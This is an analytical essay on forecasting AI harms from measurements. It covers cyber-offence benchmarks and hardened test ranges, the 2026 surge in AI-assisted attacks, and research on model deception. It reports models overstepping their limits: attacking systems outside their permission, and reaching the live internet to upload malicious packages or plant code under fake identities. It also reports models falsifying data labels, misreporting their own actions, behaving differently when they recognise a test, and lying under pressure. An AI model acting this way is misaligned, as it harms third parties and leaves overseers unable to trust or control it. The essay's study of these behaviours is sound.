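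The evidence of a jump in AI's ability to find flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026, when some of them began using Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help secure important software. If the organisations searched 3.6 times as much code with equally good tools, they might have found 3.6 times as many flaws.

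There are also signs that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw may be easier than discovering it, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws unaided. A more natural test came from curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

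The curl result has its own weakness, because earlier tools had already removed the flaws they could find, so even a better searcher might find little. But the maintainers reported few false alarms overall, as did the internet company Cloudflare. Epoch AI links this to the gain in exploit development, since a model that can build a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Measuring progress in finding flaws would require giving an old and a new model the same code and budget.

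An attacker must both find flaws and exploit them. If models could already find flaws but seldom exploit them, better exploit development alone could greatly increase the number of complete attacks, as mastering one hard step did in Palisade's replication test.

### The autumn results on real software

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, built the FrontierCyber test from real software and devices with no planted flaws. A model receives a goal, such as reaching protected data, but no hint about how to achieve it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, suggested a pause in progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates Sol only slightly above GPT-5.5, which had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found. Irregular ran the test without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use.

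GPT-6 Astra ended the pause. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Below the elite level, Irregular's difficulty labels, which it assigns partly by prediction, were a poor guide to what each model could do. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. A forecaster who expected models to progress from easy to hard challenges would have misjudged both. Neither model solved any elite challenges, and Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

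Irregular's older test of short tasks showed little of the change, because Sol was already close to the top of it. Astra raised the average on network attacks from 94% to 100%, and on finding and exploiting flaws from 85% to 100%. Although models had become much better at breaking in, they had not become noticeably better at avoiding detection, where scores still had plenty of room to rise. Astra scored 52% on that part, Sol 51%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 54%.

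Small differences between these scores mean little. Sol's score for avoiding detection was 56% in Irregular's first evaluation and 51% in the second. On FrontierCyber, it solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in an earlier version and 15% in the later one. The rise from 34 to 86 is more reliable because Irregular tested both models on the same set.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, stresses that the institute planted no route for the models to find.

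GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. AISI misjudged how long its hardest test would last despite having good access to new models and years of its own data.

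Astra's eleven successes in eleven attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. If Sol had twelve attempts, its true rate could be as high as 22%. Even on these cautious figures, the success rate more than tripled between the two models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol is also now the name of OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so the gap between Sol and Astra may reflect a choice of product as well as progress over time.

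The two Astra models had the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Time and cost can still show improvement when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, 29 times the limit AISI sets for its time horizons. A test with that limit might have missed the ability.

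AISI reports that the Astra models carried out original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. But its earlier ranges had planted attack routes, so models had less need for research, and the behaviour may have begun before it first appeared in a test.

Several features made the range easier than a well-run company's network:

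- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.
- No security team watched the network or responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off some of the usual Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation.
- By mistake, AISI gave the models more access at the start than it intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold.

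The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer possible ways in but also less to search. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring capability, because it shows what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or got round its restrictions. The lack of a security team matters more to the estimate of danger, because models had not improved at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests.

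These differences may explain why GPT-6 Astra could defeat a hardened network in AISI's test but no elite target in Irregular's. A network can follow good practice overall and still contain a weak point, especially when nobody is monitoring it. Irregular's targets were individual products that in most cases kept their normal defences.

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thinks the latest models could possibly, perhaps probably, break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It expects defenders could detect such attacks, and warns against concluding that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation. Its advice to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date is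 sensible whether the gain was a break in the trend or only fast growth.

The NCSC also expects open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, to reach a similar level during 2027. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag may be longer for the most dangerous skills. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open model, it scored far below the leading American models on ExploitBench.

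### Fast growth or a break in the trend

The 2026 results have two plausible explanations. Hacking ability may have grown at a fast but steady exponential rate and seemed to leap because testers saw only a few releases. Or the rate may have changed, first with Mythos Preview and perhaps again with GPT-6 Astra.

Steady growth explains the result on Zero Energy quite well. The range is a single task, and a model often solves a given task either every time or never, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. Testers will usually see the change from never to every time as a leap between two releases.

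FrontierCyber is more informative because it averages over 226 challenges. Astra's odds of solving one were about 3.5 times Sol's. If the odds rise in proportion to the time horizon, as in the worked example for METR's formula, this equals 1.8 doublings, or a little over eight months of growth at AISI's February rate. Measured from GPT-5.5, which was almost as good as Sol, the gain took about half a year, only moderately faster than the trend. Measured from Sol, it took less than four months, which looks like a sharp acceleration. The calculation is rough, but it shows how a small improvement followed by a large one can look like a break in the trend.

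Comparing results across companies also makes progress look smoother. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests complete, multi-stage attacks, and Irregular told Epoch AI that different companies' results on it are comparable.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn | 59% |

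The success rate of OpenAI's models more than doubled between July and the autumn. The best score from any company rose quickly but less abruptly, from 29% to 37% to 59%. The earlier record is harder to reconcile with steady growth, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored zero.

The best evidence for a real break is Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on Epoch AI's index. The index combines many tests, so one task changing from failure to success cannot account for the lead, and even the low end of the interval is three months. This supports a break in exploit development in the spring, but not in hacking as a whole. The evidence also comes from a single model, and Mythos 5 improved on that model only modestly two months later.

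Later scores on the same index would help show which explanation is right. If Mythos Preview was an isolated outlier, the best models should have returned to the old trend by about November 2026, with scores no higher than Mythos Preview's. GPT-6 Astra's score on CyScenarioBench, twice that of Mythos Preview, already counts against this. If there was one jump followed by growth at the old rate, the lead over the old trend should stay near seven months. If growth has become permanently faster, the lead should keep widening.

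Testing older models on the newer ranges would also help. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for three OpenAI models, so outsiders don't know whether Mythos Preview could have solved the range in April. If it could, most of the apparent gain between July and November had happened months earlier at another company. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. It also plans to separate runs that start outside the network from runs that start with a foothold, which would show how much the mistake in the first version helped.

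The companies could provide the most direct evidence by testing regular checkpoints with the same tools and token budget. If scores rose steadily between releases, the apparent leaps would reflect when models were released. A sharp rise between neighbouring checkpoints would show a sudden gain in capability. AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are too few to distinguish these cases. The tests would also need tasks much longer than 12 hours.

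## AI-assisted attacks on record, 2023 to 2026

Hacking is the most direct test of whether recorded harms can warn of later ones, because testers measured AI's hacking ability for three years and criminals then used it on a large scale. In autumn 2026, reports of attacks rose several-fold within weeks. Someone who had followed only earlier attacks could have predicted the kind of attack, but not how many there would be or how soon they would come.

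### From phishing emails to an espionage campaign

In 2023, an FBI official told reporters that AI was helping people with little technical skill write malicious code, though the code was still imperfect. Criminals also used it to write convincing phishing emails, according to The Record, a security news site. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In May 2025, the NCSC again forecast more frequent and intense threats. Both forecasts got the direction right, but neither key judgement included an estimate of how large the increase would be.

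A very different case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions. The agent also made mistakes, such as labelling public information as secret.

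This campaign had only a handful of successes, but it revealed much more about what AI could do than a count of victims would suggest, because an agent had carried out most of the work of real intrusions. The estimate of that share comes from Anthropic alone, which had the records of the agent's activity.

Attackers' use of AI was also changing more broadly. Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 cases from March 2025 to March 2026. In 67% of them, hackers used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Anthropic also saw hackers using AI in later, more complex stages. If these cases come from Anthropic's own services, they leave out attackers who used other companies' models or went undetected.

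### Models under test that reached real systems

During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got into real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) says the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies.

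AISI also had an incident. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that the agents involved had unrestricted access to the open internet and that human review helped limit the damage.

These incidents gave little advance warning of criminal attacks, because they became public at about the time the attacks began. They also depended on testers' mistakes, so the lack of earlier incidents may mean only that earlier tests were better isolated. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models got in by basic means in most cases. Their success therefore reflects the weakness of ordinary defences as much as the skill of the models.

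### The autumn surge

In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out most stages of an intrusion with little supervision. The developer said it was for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals and other attackers were misusing it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a backup service, gave the attackers access to systems at more than 2,250 other organisations.

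British officials were slow to see a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported about two months after it began. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase to match the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

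On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October. Their targets included governments, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA, the American cyber defence agency, said that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not say how many attacks there had been.

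In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts the reports it received of personal data exposed by unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | April | May | June | July | August | September | 1–16 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 166 | 163 | 185 | 212 | 235 | 303 | 830 |

A forecaster could have seen that reports were rising. The spring figures were already more than 50% above the average for the previous fiscal year, when the commission received 1,256 reports, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). From May to August, reports grew by about 13% a month. Extending that growth gives about 300 reports for all of October, and September's faster growth gives about 390. In the first 16 days of October, the commission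 received more than twice the higher figure, at five times September's daily rate.

### Problems with the counts

*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) attributes many of the attacks in the Japanese figures to AI tools. Greig (2026) notes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that press reports also linked ARTEX to hacks in Japan. Neither gives the share of the 830 reports that involved AI, and the commission's summary does not mention AI, so the fivefold rise does not measure AI-assisted attacks.

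The number of reports can also rise without more attacks. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak. A breach at a shared supplier can affect far more organisations. On 13 November, an attack on one Japanese data service exposed data from about 2,200 companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a survey that found fewer than ten breaches a month at such suppliers until the summer, but 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. Attackers were therefore hitting more suppliers, and each successful attack could produce many reports. The commission also dates each report by when it arrived, so some of October's reports may describe earlier attacks.

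Other errors make AI's role look smaller than it is. Victims usually see the damage but not the tool that caused it. The FBI confirmed that AI was involved in $632 million of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment scams in 2025, and said the true figure could be higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* takes this share, about 7%, as a sign that most victims cannot recognise AI, but it could equally mean that most of the scams did not use AI.

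People can also blame AI attacks for trouble they did not cause. Outages hit American companies and government agencies in mid-November, just as the FBI issued its alert about ARTEX, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence of a connection. The outages appear to be partly the result of organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

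Counting copies of the attack software avoids relying on victims. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the program. But the count included some panels that belonged to researchers and security teams, and it would miss any that attackers kept hidden.

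### The gap between ability and harm

The surge came about a year after the espionage campaign of September 2025. Tests gave less warning of a more advanced ability, since Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network only in April 2026. At least three things delayed the harm.

Anthropic could close the accounts of the spies who used Claude, and it initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and cheap and did not visibly resist requests presented as security testing. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers, who sell access to models their buyers could not otherwise use.

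Criminals also needed software that made the models useful for hacking. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that many attackers were using older models with easily defeated safeguards. Some of the ability therefore probably existed in the models before criminals had the software to use it. Johnson describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions and it found a way in within 90 minutes. Once one developer built such software, thousands of people could copy it without learning the skills themselves.

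Steady progress in AI can cause a sudden rise in attacks by lowering their cost. In the invented example below, the cost of a successful break-in halves every four months, and attackers attack only targets worth more to them than the break-in costs. The typical target is worth $1,000, about two-thirds are worth between $500 and $2,000, and very few are worth much more.

| Months from start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
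|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a successful break-in | $8,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Targets worth attacking, out of 1,000 | 1 | 23 | 159 | 500 | 841 |

For the first four months, almost nobody is worth attacking, so someone counting victims would find very few. Over the next eight months, the number of worthwhile targets rises from 23 to 500, although the cost of an attack keeps falling at the same rate. A forecaster who knew the cost and the value of the targets could have predicted the rise, much as someone who knows how reliably a model completes each step can predict its success on a long chain of steps. Real attackers would take time to notice the lower cost, which would delay the rise and could make it steeper.

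A forecaster could have combined the espionage case with a measurement of capability. If open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months, as AISI estimated for most of 2025, they would be able to run a similar campaign between March and July 2026. ARTEX appeared in July, and attackers were misusing it by August. This calculation is easier to make in hindsight, partly because AISI published its estimate only in July 2026, and it assumes that the lag on AISI's tests applies to real intrusions. Still, it comes much closer to the right date than the Japanese reports alone, which suggested only a modest increase even in September.

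### Faster and cheaper, but familiar

The best argument for relying on past harm is that the new attacks closely resembled old ones. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't. The attacks had changed in speed, persistence and cost. The agency also said that standard security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An organisation that had studied earlier break-ins and fixed the weaknesses behind them would therefore have been well protected, even if it had never thought about AI.

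This argument is convincing for a single organisation deciding what to fix. It helps less with decisions that depend on the number of attacks, such as how many investigators a government should hire or how much an insurer should charge. Speed can also matter. The FBI reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access in under three hours, so a security team that responds the next morning may be too late.

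The NCSC anticipated this kind of attack. In mid-2026, Horne said that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. He described the attacks well, but an organisation that planned around the 2028 date would have prepared too slowly. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, was more accurate about timing, warning in June that AI would transform hacking and defence within months rather than years.

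Some of the timely warnings were based on what AI could do, not on the number of attacks. Earlier in 2026, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse warned that AI's skill at finding hidden flaws raised the risk of widespread exploitation, as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports. Exploitation did spread a few months later, as he had warned, but newly discovered flaws were not the main route. The attacks the NCSC described used old weaknesses and cheap models.

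People watching how attackers used AI also had a little warning. In September, the FBI's Jason Bilnoski reported an "exponential increase" in the use of AI by criminals and states, and said the wave had not yet peaked (CyberScoop). By then, criminals had possessed ARTEX for at least several days and probably weeks.

The resemblance between old and new attacks may not last. The NCSC says current tools are easy to detect because they generate so much traffic, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. The autumn's attacks are also poor evidence of how a well-defended organisation would fare against the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra got through AISI's hardened network, whereas most of the recorded attackers used cheaper models on targets that had neglected basic security.

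## Deception

In the autumn attacks, human attackers chose the targets and the models followed their instructions. A deceptive model could instead mislead the people meant to direct it. Forecasting that danger requires knowing both how often models deceive and how well they can do it.

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that a program passed every test, although two failed. If the agent misread the results, it made a mistake. If the user asked it to play a dishonest contractor, its report shows only that it can mislead. If it read the results correctly and reported a pass because passes earn better ratings, it has a tendency to deceive. A count of false statements would not distinguish these three cases.

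Researchers cannot observe a model's intentions, so they usually define deception by behaviour. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls an output deceptive if it contradicts information the model has and would help the model reach its assigned goal if somebody believed it. This definition leaves out hallucinations, which are false statements that models make by mistake.

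### Stories about a burglar

Psychologists test whether young children understand that other people can believe something false. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, adapted these tests for ten language models. In one story, the model has sent someone to the wrong room to look for an expensive object, and has to say where that person will look. In the deception version, a burglar asks where the object is, and the model, whose role is to prevent the theft, must choose which room to point out. A harder version adds that the burglar expects a trick, so the model can mislead the burglar only by pointing to the correct room.

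Hagendorff wrote eight basic tasks, used GPT-4 to produce 120 variants of each, and presented the two options in both orders, for a total of 1,920 questions. The ranges in the table cover two kinds of story, one about pointing out a room and one about labelling a box. A model that guessed would score about 50%.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where a misled person will look | 83–99% | 98–99% |
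| Mislead a burglar | 90–98% | 98–100% |
| Mislead a burglar who expects a trick | 3–6% | 12–62% |
| The same, when told to reason step by step | 3–4% | 70–73% |

Among the earlier models, GPT-2 XL misled the burglar about 50% of the time, and text-davinci-003, a late GPT-3 model, did so 63% of the time. Hagendorff concluded that the ability had emerged in the newest models. Three years later, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still calls it unclear whether the leap came from larger models, more memorised text or newer training methods.

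The test could not show whether the ability arrived suddenly. The ten models come from several families and differ in too many ways to be placed on a single curve. Hagendorff also set the models to give their most probable answer, which hides gradual change, as multiple-choice grading does. The variants of a story share the same structure, so many answers could change together.

The score of 63% may be an early sign of the ability being tested, although Hagendorff describes it as chance level. A model that guessed would almost never score so high on several hundred independent questions. However, the questions were not independent, so a quirk in how the model read one kind of story could also explain the score.

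The harder task would have misled a forecaster in another way. ChatGPT scored far below chance, apparently because it treated the wary burglar like the trusting one. Its partial understanding lowered its score, much as earlier models had become worse at Hindsight Neglect before GPT-4 reversed the trend. Just instructing GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on one kind of story from 12% to 70%.

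A finer measure would be better for detecting slow growth. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a study by O'Gara (2023) that used a murder game called Hoodwinked. Killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with their crimes more often than killers controlled by smaller models, and the rate at which killers get away with their crimes can rise gradually.

None of this measures how inclined a model is to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the burglar stories gave the models a goal that only deception could achieve. Hagendorff also ran a version without the burglar or the goal, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the misleading option 17% of the time on average. Hagendorff then added an introduction that asked the models to imagine rivals and consider unethical strategies, with tricks to stop them refusing. GPT-4 was still the same model, with the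 same ability to deceive, but its rate rose from 0.4% to 60% on one kind of story and from 23% to 91% on the other.

### When deception would start to pay

Steinhardt (2023), in *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, argues that deception could appear suddenly even if the skill behind it grows smoothly. The argument concerns models that learn from human ratings of their answers:

1. Training strengthens whatever earns high ratings, and a convincing falsehood can earn a higher rating than a true answer.
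2. A rater who catches a blatant deception will give it a very low rating.
3. Training therefore favours blatant deception only if the model nearly always gets away with it.
4. Getting away with it takes a lot of skill, so a model might show no blatant deception until it is already good at it.

In Steinhardt's example, raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, an undetected deception gets 6.5, and a detected deception gets 1. If the model escapes detection with probability q, deception earns 6.5q + (1 − q) on average, which exceeds 6 only when q is above 10/11, or about 91%. A perfectly trained model would therefore go from never deceiving to always deceiving as q rose from 90% to 92%.

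The threshold at which deception becomes worthwhile depends on the penalty. If a detected deception still got a 4, the threshold would be 80%. Harsher ratings therefore delay deception, but they also make the first deceptions to survive training harder to catch.

Steinhardt expects a smoother change in practice, because some requests give a model a better chance of escaping detection than others. In the invented example below, about two-thirds of requests have odds of escape within a factor of 2.7 of the typical odds.

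| Typical chance of escaping detection | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests on which deception pays | 1% | 7% | 18% | 46% | 74% |

Deception rises steeply but not instantly. Raters would see very little of it, though, because the model deceives only when it has at least a 91% chance of escaping detection. When that chance is typically 80%, the model would deceive on 18% of requests, and raters would catch it on fewer than 2% of all requests.

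One objection is that people would notice clumsy attempts first, as Andrew Ng argued from the whispered game of hide-and-seek. Trial-and-error training can reward deception only after a model happens to try it, and the early attempts should mostly fail because the model does not work out the odds and wait. Milder forms also bring little penalty when a rater notices them. Steinhardt points to models that already flattered people or repeated their opinions, and limits the argument to deception that nobody could excuse as a mistake or as politeness.

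A case from July 2026 supports the objection. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a technical paper in which AISI reports that AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two of its hacking challenges. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. It failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. It is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with a real person.

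Models attempted blatant deception before they were reliably good at it, so their failures can warn people who see them. However, if developers train a model against each deception they catch, the clumsy kinds will disappear and the successful ones may remain. Someone who sees only the finished model might then miss the warning that the training records would have given.

In a 2023 essay, Steinhardt also predicted that such deception might involve a model creating fake accounts on a web forum, posting an answer there and then citing it as evidence. Three years later, AISI observed GPT-6 Astra creating fake identities to deceive software developers in a simulation, though for a different purpose. Steinhardt made the prediction when most models could only write text, by asking which actions would be advantageous once they could act on the internet.

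### Honesty and accuracy under pressure

A test that marks answers true or false cannot show how often a model lies, since a model that knows more will make fewer false statements however dishonest it is. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two by asking about each fact in different ways:

- They asked neutral questions several times to find the model's belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently when nothing encourages a lie.
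- They put the model in a situation where a falsehood would help, such as writing a press statement that would read better with a different figure.
- They counted a lie if the statement contradicted the belief, and an inaccuracy if the belief itself was wrong.

They did not count a response as a lie if the model dodged the question or had no consistent belief. To check the method, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied. Its replies matched their labels 84% of the time.

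Across 1,500 situations, GPT-4o lied in 45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27% and xAI's Grok 2 in 63%. The researchers designed the situations to draw out lies, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The Qwen2.5 family shows this pattern across seven sizes. The last row, calculated from the published figures, excludes cases where a model neither clearly lied nor clearly told the truth.

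| Parameters, in billions | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | 21% | 29% | 47% | 52% | 64% | 64% | 66% |
| Lies, out of all cases | 15% | 27% | 34% | 39% | 48% | 44% | 49% |
| Lies, out of clear answers | 49% | 51% | 52% | 57% | 64% | 60% | 68% |

Lying under pressure rose gradually in this family. The middle row exaggerates the rise, because a very small model often has no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases with no consistent belief from every model's results, the link between scale and lying weakened. It disappeared when they also used a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying in a situation if it lies in any of ten runs.

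The data show that scale did not make models more honest, but it is less clear whether scale made them more dishonest. Larger models may instead be better at doing what a situation seems to call for. Some of the test's prompts ask the model for misinformation or ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and a model that complies is being obedient as well as dishonest.

Model size was an unreliable guide to honesty. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 lied in 44% of cases, while the 405-billion-parameter version lied in 28%. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to design choices and fine-tuning. Even a standing instruction to be honest raised a small Llama 2 model's score by 12 percentage points. Someone forecasting the next model's honesty would need to know how its developer planned to train and instruct it, and scaling curves don't include that information.

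### From Sol to Astra to a model OpenAI withheld

Three OpenAI models from the second half of 2026 show how quickly conduct can improve or worsen. The best-known figures come from a test of whether a model stays within its permission. OpenAI built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models overstepped their limits. The model receives a very difficult hacking task with one authorised target. A second, vulnerable system nearby holds the answer, but the model has no permission to attack it.

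OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did so in this test, although it was much better at hacking and so had more ways to cheat. Going beyond a target is not itself deception, because a model can break into the wrong system and then report this truthfully. The result still matters for forecasting because it shows how far a tendency can shift between two releases while ability rises.

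Results also improved on tests closer to deception. The figures for falsified labels come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose findings appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Conduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a system outside its permission | 48% | 0% |
| Made misleading claims about its own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research project | 36% | 0.17% |
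| Serious misconduct in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Misleading claims about abilities may include honest mistakes. The data labels are the clearest case of deception, because Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person who asked about them. Apollo found 17 falsifications in 10,000 of Astra's runs and 36 in 100 of Sol's. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of finding none.

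For the last row, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, let each model write the next step, and had another model flag misconduct. Serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. Lesser flags, including those for deception, also fell, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low measured rate is weak evidence of good conduct. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts the fall from 48% to zero partly for this reason. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

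AISI soon found such a setting when it gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included creating fake identities and making useful contributions to a project to gain the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, attacks fell to 2 runs in 500. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes AISI as finding that Astra did such things more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI does not yet know whether Astra would act the same way against real developers.

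Astra behaved better than its predecessors in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's, though both tests involved hard hacking tasks and forbidden targets. A small change of wording also cut the rate of attacks thirtyfold, much as a short introduction had greatly changed GPT-4's answers in 2023. A model's behavior in one situation is a poor guide to its behavior in a slightly different one, so even an accurate record of past misconduct is hard to extend to new uses.

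The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reversed part of the improvement. On 28 September, less than four weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the model's planned October release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about which actions it had taken, and was not always honest about them. Jain said it had also done worse at asking permission before going ahead, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The article gives no rates to compare with GPT-6 Astra's, so the size of the change is unknown.

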